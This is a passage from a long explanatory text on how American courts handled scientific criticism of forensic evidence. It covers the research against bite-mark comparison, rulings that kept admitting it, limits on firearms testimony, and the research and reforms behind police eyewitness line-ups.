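In 2007 Mary and Peter Bush, who were married and led a research team at the State University of New York at Buffalo, began testing the dentists' two assumptions, that everyone's teeth are unique and that skin preserves a bite in a usable form. They used statistical models to examine how much people's teeth differ. They also clamped dental moulds onto the skin of human cadavers and studied the marks. Earlier researchers had used animal skin. The Bushes' first paper came out in January 2009, a month before the National Academies report. They found no scientific basis for the first assumption and no support for the second. *The Washington Post*'s account of their work appears in Open Casebook's *The Persistent Past*, a set of readings for law students.

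Bite-mark dentists objected that the clamp used to make the laboratory bites only moves up and down, while a real attacker's jaw also moves sideways and the victim pulls away. Mary Bush agreed that the laboratory bites were different, but said they should have left clearer marks than a real attack would. That seems right, since dentists who cannot read a clean impression in still skin are unlikely to do better after a struggle. Bush later wrote that the distortion in skin "is not predictable". This matters more than the size of the distortion, because examiners could correct for a distortion that was always the same.

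The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies these dentists, ran an earlier test at a workshop in 1999. Examiners tried to match four bite marks to seven sets of teeth. Critics put the rate of false matches at about 63%, the number lawyers quote most often. Defenders of the method reply that the board did not design the workshop to measure error.

Part of the dispute is about how to calculate the error rate. Four marks and seven sets of teeth make 28 possible pairings, of which 24 are wrong. Suppose an examiner names one set of teeth for each mark and gets three of the four wrong. Then 75% of the examiner's matches are false, but the examiner has accepted only 3 of the 24 wrong pairings, or 12.5%. A juror who hears a dentist declare a match would want to know how often such matches are wrong, which is the 75% figure. But that figure also depends on how many wrong candidates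 the test organisers supplied, so it does not apply directly to a case with one suspect.

The board's 2015 study is harder to dispute because it asked simpler questions. Iain Pretty and Adam Freeman, both bite-mark dentists, were worried about the number of wrongful convictions in their field. They showed photographs of 100 injuries to nearly forty certified dentists and asked whether there was enough evidence to say if each injury was a human bite, whether it was one, and whether it showed distinct arches and individual teeth. According to PCAST, the dentists agreed unanimously on the first question in 4 of the 100 cases. At least 90% of them agreed on all three questions in only 8.

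They disagreed so much that many of them must have been wrong, whatever the truth about each injury. Freeman, a former president of the board, called the result "horrifying" and gave up bite-mark comparison.

A smaller study at the University of Glamorgan in Wales also tested whether dentists would give the same answers twice. Researchers sent 23 of them four sets of photographs, then the same sets again eight weeks later. The dentists disagreed with one another about which marks were bites, and some changed their answers the second time. Most were beginners or students, so the study is weaker evidence about experienced examiners than Pretty and Freeman's.

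In March 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a review of bite mark analysis. Its reviewers found that the data did not support three premises of the method: that front teeth are unique to each person, that skin consistently takes an accurate impression of them, and that examiners can analyse the impression accurately enough to exclude or not exclude someone as the biter. The last finding went further than most earlier criticism, which had concentrated on claims to have identified the biter. The 2009 committee had thought it reasonable to assume that bite marks could sometimes rule a suspect out.

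### The dentists' defence, and what "not excluded" can do

*Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* (Morgan, 2024), an article for the American Bar Association, describes the dentists' organisations' joint reply to the NIST review. The organisations accepted that nobody knows how accurately skin records a bite, but argued that a mark can still hold enough detail to rule someone out, as a partial fingerprint or a tyre track can. They called the disagreement among examiners a "major issue" and blamed it on poor research methods and the lack of a minimum standard for photographs. They also pointed out that no ethics board would let researchers bite living volunteers as an attacker would.

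Morgan accepts little of this. Bite-mark dentists have no equivalent of the detailed guidance that tells fingerprint examiners when a partial print is too poor to use. The Bushes' published photographs look clear and seem to meet the board's own standards. A real ethical obstacle explains why a test is missing, but it gives no reason to trust the method without one.

Some of the response was more personal. Five dentists who held or had held posts on the board called Mary Bush's testimony in an Ohio case "reprehensible and inexcusable" in a letter that a journal declined to print. At a board dinner in February 2014, a Manhattan prosecutor who had challenged Bush's position in court mocked her appearance in a speech, and other board members complained.

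The board did revise its rules, in 2013, 2016 and 2018. The 2016 revision, which came seven years after the National Academies report, stopped examiners from naming one person as the biter. A dentist may now report only that a suspect is excluded, that a suspect is not excluded, or that the comparison is inconclusive. The change helped some prisoners. Sheila Denton won a new trial in Georgia in 2020 after three forensic dentists, including one who had testified for the prosecution at her original trial, told the court that the bite mark would no longer count against her under the 2016 rules.

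The force of "not excluded" depends on how many suspects there are. The Expert Witness Institute, a British body, describes an English murder case in which only a small boy's mother, Sian Hedges, and her partner could have hurt him. A dentist told the jury that a mark on the boy's back was probably a bite. He said the partner's teeth could not have made it, but Hedges's could have, because one of her canines was rotated. He acknowledged that other people might have similar teeth, but because there were only two suspects, ruling out the partner left only Hedges.

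When Hedges tried to appeal, the judges accepted the evidence. They reasoned that the American miscarriages of justice had come from dentists who claimed that teeth were unique, and that this dentist had not claimed that. But the case against Hedges rested on the dentist's ability to exclude her partner, and NIST's reviewers could not find data showing that dentists can do this. The profession had made the rest of the method easier to defend in court by giving up its boldest claim.

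### How one clear bite became a precedent

Before 1975, forensic dentists generally doubted that a bite in skin could identify anyone. That year, in *People v. Marx*, a California court admitted a match between a suspect's teeth and a bite on a murder victim's nose. The mark was unusually clear, and the suspect's teeth were unusual. According to Houck, one of the two researchers who checked the FBI's hair matches against DNA, the defence objected that the evidence was new, and the judges answered that X-rays, dental models and photographs were all established techniques.

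The answer did not address the new step, which was inferring a person's identity from a bruise. Nobody doubted that cameras and moulds worked, but none of those techniques had been used to test that inference. The court did recognise that most bite marks lack such detail, but later courts cited the ruling for marks that were much less clear.

Four years later, four dentists linked the serial killer Ted Bundy, whose teeth were also unusual, to a bite on one of his victims. The trial made the method famous. Each dentist went on to work on hundreds of cases and, according to Morgan, later contributed to a wrongful conviction. Two became president of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences.

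Later judges could simply cite these rulings. *Forensic Science* (Giannelli, 2018) quotes Nancy Gertner, a former federal trial judge, as saying that a busy judge can rely on decades of case law and expect the appeal court to find no abuse of discretion.

The 2009 report gave defence lawyers new grounds to challenge bite-mark evidence. In *People v. Dean*, a Manhattan murder case, Judge Maxwell Wiley held a hearing in 2013 on whether bite-mark comparison met the Frye test, the first such hearing since the report. Mary Bush and a statistician from the 2009 committee testified for the defence. The prosecutor, Melissa Mourges, urged Wiley to count only the opinions of people who had "actually done real world cases". Michael Saks, a law professor who filed a brief for the defence, compared this to asking only astrologers about astrology. He said that judges considering voiceprints had admitted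 the evidence every time they consulted only voiceprint analysts, and rejected it every time they consulted scientists more widely.

Wiley admitted the bite mark evidence and gave no written reasons. The District Attorney's office said he had found that the field "comports with New York State law".

### Two courts, four months apart

In 2015 a federal judge in Illinois ruled in *Starks v. City of Waukegan*, a civil suit by a man wrongly convicted largely on bite-mark evidence. The judge repeated the 63% figure with an exclamation mark and thought it "doubtful" that bite-mark analysis would satisfy Rule 702 in a federal trial. Four months later, in *State v. O'Connell*, a Florida judge applied a state rule worded the same as Rule 702 and let a jury hear a bite-mark expert. Garrett and Fabricant compare the two rulings in *The Myth of the Reliability Test*.

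The Florida judge knew about the 63% figure. He wrote that bite-mark analysis is "a comparison-based science", so the lack of a database or of error studies did not make it unreliable. He followed a 2012 ruling by Texas's highest criminal court that measuring an error rate is not always an appropriate test for a method based partly on experience. He added that Florida courts had accepted bite marks since 1984, and he judged acceptance by the views of bite-mark experts. Less than three months later, the Texas Forensic Science Commission asked Texas judges to stop admitting bite-mark evidence.

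The judge dismissed Starks's civil suit, so doubting the method did not deprive anyone of evidence. The Florida judge would have had to take a witness away from prosecutors in a pending case. The National Academies committee had noticed that civil courts seemed stricter, but that may not fully explain why the two judges differed.

### Ross, Fortin and Prante

Pennsylvania came closest to a real test of bite-mark evidence. Paul Ross faced a retrial for a 2004 murder, and his lawyer asked for a hearing on the bite-mark evidence in the case. The Altoona Mirror's *Judge permits bite mark evidence for Ross retrial* (2017) reported that Judge Jolene Kopriva refused because the challenge concerned "an existing scientific field, not a novel methodology". She would let the dentist testify within the board's guidelines.

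An appeal court overruled her in November 2019 and ordered the hearing. Citing PCAST, the judges found signs that even forensic dentists disagreed about whether the method was reliable. They also said that Kopriva should have looked beyond dentistry, because bite-mark analysis draws on other sciences.

The challenge to the bite-mark evidence ended without a ruling because the prosecutor dropped the evidence in 2020 so that the case could go to trial. The jury heard 50 witnesses in April 2021 and had reached a verdict, still sealed, when Ross pleaded no contest in exchange for a sentence of 42 to 84 years. The Altoona Mirror's *Ross takes plea deal* (2021) reports that his lawyer and the prosecutor both preferred a certain outcome to unsealing the verdict.

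A New Jersey appeal court considered the scientific criticism of bite-mark evidence in *State v. Fortin* in June 2020, after the jury had convicted. The judges called the PCAST report and similar criticism "cumulative", meaning it added nothing important to what the defence already had. They also observed that no court in the United States had excluded expert testimony on bite-mark identification. That observation makes it harder for a later judge to be the first to exclude it.

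In *People v. Prante* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court did not have to decide whether bite-mark comparison works. Prante, convicted decades earlier, had won an order for a Frye hearing. The justices reversed that order because the Frye test is a rule of evidence, and breaking it does not by itself violate the constitution. They added that courts had considered bite marks reliable at the time of Prante's trial, that prosecutors had not knowingly presented false testimony, and that the other evidence against him was considerable.

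North Carolina's highest court avoided the question the same year, in the case of Jonathan Richardson, who was on death row for killing a four-year-old girl. A dentist had written that he believed "with a high level of confidence" that Richardson had bitten her. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2021) from the Innocence Project and the Wilson Center for Science and Justice asked the court to declare such evidence inadmissible, but took no position on whether the testimony had affected the verdict. According to Hyde's *Case Summary — State v. Richardson* (2023), the justices declined to consider the method's validity because Richardson had conceded that he was the only person looking after the girl and had not objected to much of the testimony.

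Each of these courts had a respectable reason. Judges are supposed to decide the case in front of them, and Richardson would probably have lost even without the dentist's testimony. But appeal judges don't have to rule on the science if they can uphold a conviction on other evidence, and prosecutors who fear a bad ruling can withdraw the witness. Together, these practices can leave the scientific question unresolved for decades.

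### Has any American court excluded a match?

In 2018 Giannelli found no reported rejection of bite mark evidence, in 2020 the New Jersey judges knew of none, and in June 2024 Morgan wrote that no American court had ruled it inadmissible. No ruling that clearly changes this had come to light by December 2026. *State v. Roden*, a 2019 Oregon appeal decision cited in the Innocence Project's brief, may be an exception. But even if the court found that the judge should have kept the match from the jury, that would not bar the method from the state's courts.

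Texas is a special case because a state agency's recommendation may have kept bite-mark evidence out of its courts in practice. In February 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended a moratorium on the evidence until researchers could validate the method. Prosecutors had already agreed that bite-mark testimony against Steven Chaney was invalid. A dentist had told Chaney's jury that the odds of another person having left the mark were one in a million. The commission cannot bind judges, but Morgan reports that Texas courts have deferred to it.

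Appeal courts have also overturned old convictions. The Mississippi Supreme Court vacated Eddie Lee Howard's death sentence partly because the dentists' board no longer allowed the kind of testimony used to convict him, and Louisiana's highest court threw out Jimmie Duncan's conviction in June 2026 (Bowers, 2026, *Louisiana death row prisoner freed after bite mark evidence deemed ‘scientifically indefensible’*). Those rulings should make it hard to offer a bite mark match in either state again, but in both cases the jury had already heard the evidence.

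There is no ruling excluding bite marks on the public record, though an unreported one may well exist, because trial judges often rule without publishing anything. On that record, the delay had lasted more than 17 years by December 2026 if counted from the National Academies report, and about 27 if counted from the 1999 workshop.

### How judges treat other criticised methods

Bite marks could be an exception, since few cases involve them. Garrett and Fabricant examined whether state judges apply the reliability test to forensic evidence. They collected criminal rulings from states that had copied the 2000 version of Rule 702. More than 850 mentioned the rule's reliability standards, but only 229 quoted the rule and discussed reliability even briefly. Appeal judges upheld the exclusion of a defence expert in 34 of the 229, and ruled in 16 that the trial judge should have excluded a prosecution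 expert. Most of the other rulings admitted the evidence, usually by citing precedent or the expert's qualifications.

Fabricant works for the Innocence Project, but a bigger problem with the comparison is that it covers only rulings that reached an appeal court. A defendant whose expert is excluded can appeal if convicted. If a judge excludes a prosecution expert and the jury acquits, prosecutors generally can't appeal, so the exclusion never appears in such a survey. The 34 and the 16 therefore don't measure how often trial judges exclude each side's experts. The judges' reasoning is better evidence, because they could have discussed error rates in any of the 229 cases and rarely did.

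A defendant who shows that expert testimony was unreliable may still lose the appeal. In *State v. McPhaul* (2017), a North Carolina appeals court held that a fingerprint examiner should not have testified to a match when she could explain her conclusion only by citing her training and experience. The court found the error harmless because of the other evidence and upheld the conviction.

Courts were slow to cite the National Academies report. Maltese (2013), in *The Effect of the NAS Report Upon Courts*, counted 25 federal and 26 state published decisions that had cited it by August 2012, little more than one a month nationwide. Shooter (2019), in *100 Years of the National Research Council*, read 644 appellate decisions citing any of six National Academies reports on forensic science, going back to 1992. Precedent was the strongest influence she found on the decisions. Judges also deferred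 to trial courts, protected finality and assumed that experts were reliable and lawyers competent.

The Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, keeps a database of rulings that followed the 2016 PCAST report. It has 124 entries, with decisions up to August 2024, and one decision appears twice. Sorted by the database's own labels, they come out like this:

| What the court did | Entries |
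|---|---|
| Upheld admission on appeal | 37 |
| Admitted the evidence without limits | 21 |
| Admitted it with limits that the government proposed or accepted | 7 |
| Imposed limits on the testimony | 18 |
| Excluded testimony | 6 |
| Excluded a defence expert | 5 |
| Found an error in admitting it, but a harmless one | 6 |
| Ordered a hearing on admissibility | 4 |
| Ordered a new trial or reversed the conviction | 5 |
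| Reversed an exclusion | 1 |
| Mixed results, other rulings and passing remarks | 14 |

The six exclusions are less significant than they first appear. In one, a Florida federal judge barred an expert for the defence. In another, the judge had let the fingerprint evidence in, and the case ended over the defendant's right to a speedy trial. A third concerned an expert for a man suing over his arrest. The fourth was John Ausby's retrial, where prosecutors wanted to read out old testimony from FBI examiners who had since died. In the fifth, a New York judge rejected a DNA program, but the defendants had already pleaded guilty and the laboratory had already dropped the program.

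In *United States v. Ortiz*, in June 2024, a federal judge in California excluded a DNA result from a handgun because the sample probably mixed DNA from six people, and the software's error rate rises with the number of contributors. PCAST had set a numerical limit on when such methods could be trusted, and the judge could compare the sample with it.

The database covers decisions that discuss PCAST and some related ones, so it is not a random sample. Its keeper also belongs to a department that has formally rejected PCAST's reasoning. The database lists only four bite-mark rulings, and Richardson's is missing. Still, it offers little evidence that judges exclude criticised forensic methods.

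### Firearms: judges change the wording

Judges have done more about firearms comparison, which accounts for 76 of the 124 entries. In 23 of the 76, they limited what the examiner could say or held the government to limits it had accepted. *Judging Firearms Evidence*, a law review article covering more than a century of rulings, counts over 300 decisions, more than half of them since 2009. The increase came after the scientists' reports, when *Daubert* had already been in force for sixteen years.

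The strictest early limit on firearms testimony came from Washington, D.C. Police had found a cartridge casing at the scene of a 2016 killing and a pistol that an officer saw someone throw away. A firearms examiner concluded that the pistol had fired the casing. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), Judge Todd Edelman heard from several experts, reviewed the studies and ruled that the examiner could say, at most, that the pistol "cannot be excluded" as the source. Other judges have allowed stronger testimony. One in Delaware let an examiner use the word "match" as long as he did not claim certainty.

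Edelman had asked how often examiners are right, and his ruling worried prosecutors in a later case before him. They asked independent examiners to check the city laboratory's finding that one gun had fired the casings found at two killings. The outside examiners found that two different guns had fired them. The laboratory's own staff looked again and agreed, but after a meeting with managers they reported the result as "inconclusive". An accrediting body suspended the laboratory, and the city disbanded its firearms unit.

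Limiting how examiners word their testimony may help defendants less than it appears to. One experiment with mock jurors found that "cannot exclude" wording affected verdicts, but the article expresses doubt that wording limits in general tell jurors enough about a method's weaknesses.

Firearms examiners, unlike bite-mark dentists, then helped to supply the missing tests. In 2016, PCAST had found one well-designed black-box study. By December 2021, a federal judge in Washington State counted three and planned to tell the jury that their false-match rates could be as high as 1 in 46, 1 in 67 and 1 in 200. Prosecutors began citing the new studies as proof that the method was valid. In April 2024, another judge on Edelman's court, in *United States v. Green*, found the new tests well designed and their error rates low. He admitted the examiner's identification within the government's own limits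 on wording.

The new studies left room for argument, especially over how to count "inconclusive" answers. Suppose a test includes 1,000 pairs from different guns, and examiners wrongly match 10, call 400 inconclusive and correctly reject 590. The error rate is 1% if the errors are divided by all 1,000 pairs, but about 1.7% if they are divided by only the 600 definite answers. PCAST preferred to leave out the inconclusive answers, because a jury hears about a match only when the examiner declares one. In 2022 a federal judge in the Virgin Islands agreed.

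Courts considering the same studies have reached different results. In March 2023 a federal appeal court covering Oklahoma upheld firearms testimony, contrasting the field with bite marks, which PCAST had found to be far from meeting its standard. Three months later Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial for Kobina Abruquah, ruling that an examiner may say only whether a bullet is consistent or inconsistent with a particular gun. In August 2024 a California appeal court reversed a conviction after an examiner criticised the PCAST report on cross-examination but could not name a study that supported his method.

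## Eyewitness identification: how police line-up rules were rewritten

Judges can screen a firearms examiner's testimony for reliability under *Daubert*, but they apply a different, looser test to eyewitness testimony because eyewitnesses are not experts. Most reforms to eyewitness identification came from police departments and state lawmakers, who changed how officers collect identifications.

### How a line-up produces a wrong answer

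In a line-up, police show a witness one suspect among several people they know to be innocent, called fillers. American police usually do this with six photographs. When the Police Executive Research Forum surveyed departments in 2011, 94% used photo line-ups and 21% used live ones. About 62% also used show-ups, in which officers present a single person to the witness, often near the scene soon after the crime.

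Comparing the faces in a line-up can help a witness find the culprit if he is there. If he is not, one face will still look more like him than the others do, and a witness who assumes he is there will tend to choose it. The psychologist Gary Wells described this in 1984 as relative judgement. Police know the witness is mistaken if she picks a filler, but they take her choice of an innocent suspect as confirmation of their theory.

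Innocent suspects may be common in police line-ups. A field experiment with the Houston police, published in 2016, estimated that 65% of line-ups included one. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) explains that this figure comes from a statistical model, because nobody knows for certain who is guilty in a real case.

Even a careful witness can identify the wrong person. In 1984 a man with a knife raped Jennifer Thompson, a college student. She made a point of memorising his face. When police showed her photographs, she went back and forth between two men for several minutes, then chose Ronald Cotton without being sure. By the trial she was certain. Cotton served ten and a half years before DNA testing showed in 1995 that Bobby Poole was the rapist.

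In 1978 Wells divided the causes of eyewitness errors into two groups. Estimator variables, such as the lighting, the distance and whether the attacker had a weapon, are fixed by the time police arrive, and courts can only estimate their effect. The justice system controls system variables, such as who runs the line-up and what the witness hears beforehand. A police chief can change these with a written order, so research on them was of obvious use to police.

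### Four changes and the experiments behind them

That research took twenty years to lead to professional recommendations. In 1996 the American Psychology-Law Society appointed a group of researchers to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998), became known as the white paper and contained four main recommendations.

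One change was to warn witnesses that the culprit might not be in the line-up. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine had tested this warning in 1981 by staging an act of vandalism in front of a lecture audience and then holding live line-ups. When the vandal was absent, 78% of witnesses led to expect him picked somebody, compared with 33% of those warned that he might not be there. When the vandal was present, the warning did not reduce correct identifications.

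Another was to choose fillers who fit the witness's description, so that the suspect doesn't stand out. In a 1980 experiment, Rod Lindsay and Wells staged thefts and varied how closely the fillers resembled the suspect. With poor fillers, witnesses picked the thief 71% of the time and an innocent lookalike 70% of the time, so an identification was almost no evidence of guilt. Better fillers cut those figures to 58% and 31%, a much larger drop for innocent suspects, though more thieves also escaped identification.

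The white paper also recommended that the officer running the line-up should not know which person is the suspect. Researchers call this a double-blind line-up, after medical trials in which neither doctor nor patient knows who has the real drug. In 1998 the case for it rested mostly on the analogy with those trials, because few people had tested it on line-ups. In a 2009 experiment, Sarah Greathouse and Margaret Kovera found that picking the suspect was about twice as strong a sign of guilt when the person running the line-up did not know who the suspect was. An officer who does know may influence the witness unintentionally, for example by glancing or pausing at the suspect's photograph.

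The last was to record the witness's confidence immediately, before anyone comments on her choice. Wells and Amy Bradfield had shown 352 people a security video of a gunman and then photographs that did not include him. Every one of them wrongly identified someone. The experimenters told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect." Those people later remembered having been more certain, having had a better view and having paid closer attention than people who were told nothing. A witness who hears such a remark can mislead a jury months later without meaning to.

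These experiments used volunteers, mostly students, who knew that no one would go to prison because of their answer. They are good evidence that each influence exists, but weaker evidence of how large it is in a police station. Clark, a psychologist at the University of California, Riverside, stresses that procedures which protect innocent suspects can also let guilty ones go unidentified, and the filler experiment supports this.

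### The Supreme Court's test, and how suggestion helps pass it

The constitutional rule dates from 1977, a year before Wells's paper. In *Manson v. Brathwaite*, an undercover officer in Connecticut bought heroin from a man he saw through a partly open door. A colleague left one photograph on his desk, and the officer said it showed the seller. The justices accepted that the procedure was suggestive but upheld the identification because they found it reliable.

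Since then, judges have first asked whether police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure. Even when they did, the jury can hear the identification if it seems reliable on five factors. Beety lists these in a law review article: how good a view the witness had, how closely she was paying attention, how accurate her earlier description was, how certain she was, and how much time passed between the crime and the identification.

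Courts usually rely on the witness's own account for three of the five factors, her view, attention and certainty, and Wells and Bradfield's experiment showed that one encouraging remark inflates all three. The more an officer influences the witness, the more reliable she will look to the judge who is deciding whether that influence mattered. Wells and Deah Quinlivan made this criticism in 2009. The justices could not have known about these experiments when they adopted the test, because nobody had run them yet, but the Court has kept it since.

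The New Jersey case that led to the most thorough judicial rejection of it shows how this works. On New Year's Day 2003, two men entered an apartment in Camden, and one shot Rodney Harper. The other held James Womble at gunpoint in a dark hallway. Womble had been drinking and smoking crack cocaine. About two weeks later, a detective from outside the investigation read him the proper warnings and showed him eight photographs. Womble narrowed them to two but could not choose between them. The lead investigators then came in and promised to protect him from any threats. One told him, "just do what you have to do, and we'll be out of here." When Womble saw the photographs again, he slammed his hand on the table at the picture of Larry Henderson.

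The trial judge found the identification reliable, partly because Womble showed no doubt and partly because he had fixed his attention on a man who "had a gun on him." Psychologists consider a gun a reason to doubt an identification, because witnesses tend to look at the weapon instead of the face.

On appeal, the New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a special master, who heard seven experts and received hundreds of studies. In August 2011, the court ruled in *State v. Henderson* that the old test neither measured reliability well nor deterred police misconduct. The opinion was unanimous and ran to 134 pages, according to McNeill's *Monahan, Garrett Cited in "Landmark" Opinion on Eyewitness ID*. A defendant with some evidence of suggestion could now have a hearing on every factor that might have affected the witness's memory, and jurors would get fuller instructions. But the judges refused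 to exclude identifications automatically when police break the rules, and expected most identifications to still be admitted. Apart from Henderson and one other defendant, the new rules applied only to future cases.

Five months later, in *Perry v. New Hampshire*, the U.S. Supreme Court took a different approach. A woman had pointed from her window at a man who happened to be standing beside a police officer. The justices held 8–1 that the Constitution requires a judge to check an identification for reliability only if police arranged the suggestive circumstances. They relied on cross-examination, expert witnesses and jury instructions to deal with other unreliable identifications. The evidence that these safeguards work is mixed. Rakoff and Loftus, a federal judge and a memory researcher, report that expert testimony helped jurors tell good identifications from bad in some studies, but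 in others only made them doubt every witness.

Oregon's highest court moved toward New Jersey's approach in November 2012, in *State v. Lawson*. Prosecutors there must now first show that an identification rests on what the witness saw, and the judge can still limit or exclude it. Alaska's highest court followed in 2016 and Connecticut's in 2018. Schmidt and Steblay write in a handout for Minnesota lawyers that nearly every court to bring the science into its rulings after *Henderson* has cited it. But according to the Duke Center for Science and Justice's *New Article from Garrett, Albright First to Explore Intersection of Law, Science*, courts in only a few states have incorporated the research, while legislatures and police have done far more.

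### From voluntary guide to state law

The year after the white paper, the Justice Department published a non-binding national guide written by a panel of police, lawyers and researchers. It advised officers to warn witnesses that the culprit might not be in the line-up and to record each witness's confidence, but it left blind line-ups for further research.

In 2001, New Jersey became the first state to go further, because its attorney general is also the chief of law enforcement and could issue guidelines for the whole state. Wherever practical, someone other than the lead investigator was to run the line-up and show the witness the photographs one at a time. In most other states, reformers had to persuade a legislature or each department in turn.

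The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) endorsed blind line-ups, standard warnings, immediate confidence statements and video recording. It also recommended that judges ask basic questions about an identification even if the defence has not objected, because lawyers may not know the research. In January 2017 the Justice Department issued a memo on how its own agencies should run photo line-ups, eighteen years after publishing its guide for other agencies.

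The states that acted are hard to count because sources use different criteria. AlterNet's *The Top Reason Innocent People Land in Jail* (2009) counted any state that had taken action. Brown and Saloom (2014) counted only statutes, and called many of them limited. Lurie-Moroni's *Nebraska Latest State to Achieve Eyewitness Identification Reform* (2016) also counted court rules and widespread voluntary adoption. The Christian Science Monitor's *US states change up suspect lineup policies to improve accuracy* counted states where police had the new policies. The best figure for binding law comes from Albright and Garrett's *The Law and Science of Eyewitness Evidence* (2022), which analysed every statute they found.

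| Year | States | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | New Jersey's guidelines |
| 2009 | 9 | Any action |
| About 2013 | 12 | Statutes, many limited |
| 2016 | 18 | Statutes, court rules or wide voluntary adoption |
| About 2018 | About 25 | Police policies of any kind |
| 2022 | 24 | Statutes; 29 states had a model policy |
| 2026 | At least 25 | The 24 statutes plus Indiana's, if no state has repealed one |

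Half the states had a law on line-ups 28 years after the white paper and 48 years after Wells's article. The number rose fastest after 2014, which the Christian Science Monitor attributes to the National Academies report and heavier lobbying by the Innocence Project. The Innocence Project could point to DNA exonerations, about 69% of which involved a mistaken identification, according to NACDL's *Eyewitness ID*.

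State line-up laws vary. Minnesota passed one in 2020 that binds every police agency in the state, according to the Great North Innocence Project. Louisiana required blind line-ups in 2018, after the release of a man named Alexander, who went to prison at 21 with a life sentence and was freed at 58. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Police Are Changing Lineups to Avoid False IDs* (2018) describes how the victim's "tentative" choice of him had become certain by the trial. Indiana's first law, signed in May 2025, covers warnings, fillers and witness confidence. *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* (Sanford, 2025) notes that the law does not require blind line-ups, but it does require other evidence before police build a line-up around a face-recognition match.

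### What police departments do

*Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification* (Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on what police do in practice, as opposed to what laws and model policies prescribe. It compares answers from a national sample questioned in about 2021 with those the Police Executive Research Forum collected ten years earlier.

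| Photo line-ups | 2011 | About 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Department has a written policy | 36% | 92% |
| Witness hears that the culprit may be absent | 84% | 86% |
| Witness hears that she need not choose anyone | 56% | 89% |
| Department asks how confident she is | 85% | 84% |
| Department requires video recording | 21% | 48% |

The rise in written policies is large, but only 73 departments answered that question. The survey had a 22% response rate, and departments with a written policy were probably more likely to reply, so the true share with one is likely below 92%. The share giving the main warning changed little. Most departments already gave it by 2011, and one in seven still did not a decade later.

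Blind line-ups are the hardest change to measure. When Amendola and colleagues asked departments who knew which photograph showed the suspect, 13% said nobody involved did, and 27% said the officer running the line-up knew. Another 55% said the case detective knew, which is a problem only if the detective also shows the photographs. Four in five departments told the officer to stay where he could not see what the witness was looking at, which is easier to arrange and gives much of the same protection. Some departments said they struggled to find an independent officer to run a blind line-up.

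Few of them had learned any of this from scientists. When asked what had shaped their photo line-up rules over the previous decade, 68% named local prosecutors, 53% a professional association and 10% a psychologist or social scientist. Only 4% named the 2014 National Academies report, though its findings may have reached more of them indirectly, since the police chiefs' association revised its model policy two years later.

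### One at a time or all together

New Jersey's guidelines included a rule that was not among the white paper's four recommendations. Officers had to show the photographs one at a time (a sequential line-up) instead of the usual six together (a simultaneous line-up). This was meant to prevent relative judgement, in which a witness compares the faces and picks the one most like the culprit. That is harder to do when the witness must say yes or no to each face before seeing the next.

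In the first experiment, in 1985, Lindsay and Wells staged a theft and showed witnesses six photographs, either all together or one at a time (a sequential line-up). When the thief was among the photographs, 58% of witnesses who saw them together picked him, compared with 50% of those who saw them one at a time. When the researchers replaced him with an innocent lookalike, 43% of the first group and 17% of the second picked the lookalike. Later laboratory studies also found that sequential line-ups reduced wrong choices, but with a larger drop in correct ones. A 2001 review pooled these studies and found that sequential line-ups cut wrong choices from 51% to 28% when the culprit was absent, and correct choices from 50% to 35% when he was present.

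Advocates summed up such results as a ratio, correct identifications divided by false ones, which rose from 1.3 to 2.9 in the 1985 experiment. But the ratio also rises when witnesses simply become more cautious. Suppose 100 witnesses see a line-up that includes the culprit, and 30 are sure they recognise him while another 30 think they probably do. Another 100 see a line-up with an innocent suspect, and 3 are sure he is the culprit while 17 think he probably is. If everyone with an opinion picks, police get 60 correct identifications and 20 false ones, a ratio of 3. If only the sure witnesses pick, police get 30 correct and 3 false, a ratio of 10. The ratio more than triples although nobody's memory is any better, and police lose 30 correct identifications.

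From about 2012, researchers including John Wixted and Laura Mickes used a method from signal detection theory to separate the two effects. They compared the procedures at the same rate of false identifications, so that witnesses' caution could not explain any difference. Measured this way, sequential line-ups did no better than simultaneous ones, and in several studies did slightly worse. One explanation is that seeing the faces together lets a witness disregard the features they all share, which can't help her tell them apart.

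Trials with real witnesses did not settle whether sequential line-ups work better than simultaneous ones. In 2006, Illinois published a comparison from three police departments in which sequential line-ups produced fewer identifications of suspects (45% against 60%) and more of fillers (9% against 3%). But officers knew who the suspect was only in the simultaneous line-ups, where they may have steered witnesses away from fillers. A better-designed trial in four cities used computers for both kinds of line-up, run by officers who did not know who the suspect was. Witnesses chose fillers about 18% of the time in simultaneous line-ups and about 12% in sequential ones, and chose suspects about equally often in both. Palo Alto University's *Sequential Lineup Procedure Shows Advantage over Simultaneous* describes the benefit in the published study as real but relatively small.

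Karen Amendola and Wixted then used the other evidence against each suspect in some of the same cases to estimate who was guilty. Their results favoured simultaneous line-ups. So did the Houston experiment, in which robbery detectives used several methods, including blind versions of simultaneous and sequential line-ups. Wixted and Mickes reported in 2025 that a laboratory study designed to resemble the Houston experiment gave similar results. In the laboratory study, the researchers knew who the culprit was. This is the strongest evidence for simultaneous line-ups, although Wixted and Mickes had also helped to run the Houston study.

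The 2014 National Academies committee accepted that accuracy should be measured separately from witnesses' caution, and said there was not yet enough evidence to prefer either simultaneous or sequential line-ups. It also saw why the old ratio had appealed. A juror wants to know how likely the person the witness picked is to be guilty, and a procedure that makes witnesses cautious can improve that likelihood while making them worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. The choice depends partly on how many missed culprits a society will accept to spare an innocent suspect. *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2024) found experts divided. The International Association of Chiefs of Police treats both methods as valid, while NACDL, the defence lawyers' association, still asks for sequential line-ups.

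Police practice moved in the opposite direction from the research. In the 2013 report on the earlier survey, about 30% of departments used sequential line-ups. In about 2021, 61% used only sequential line-ups, 24% used only simultaneous ones, and just a third had heard that the advantage of sequential line-ups was in doubt. Amendola and colleagues think most departments were acting on the older findings. Amendola, Mickes and a third member of the team have all published work in favour of simultaneous line-ups, so their remarks about police relying on outdated findings deserve some caution, but the figures on use are clear.

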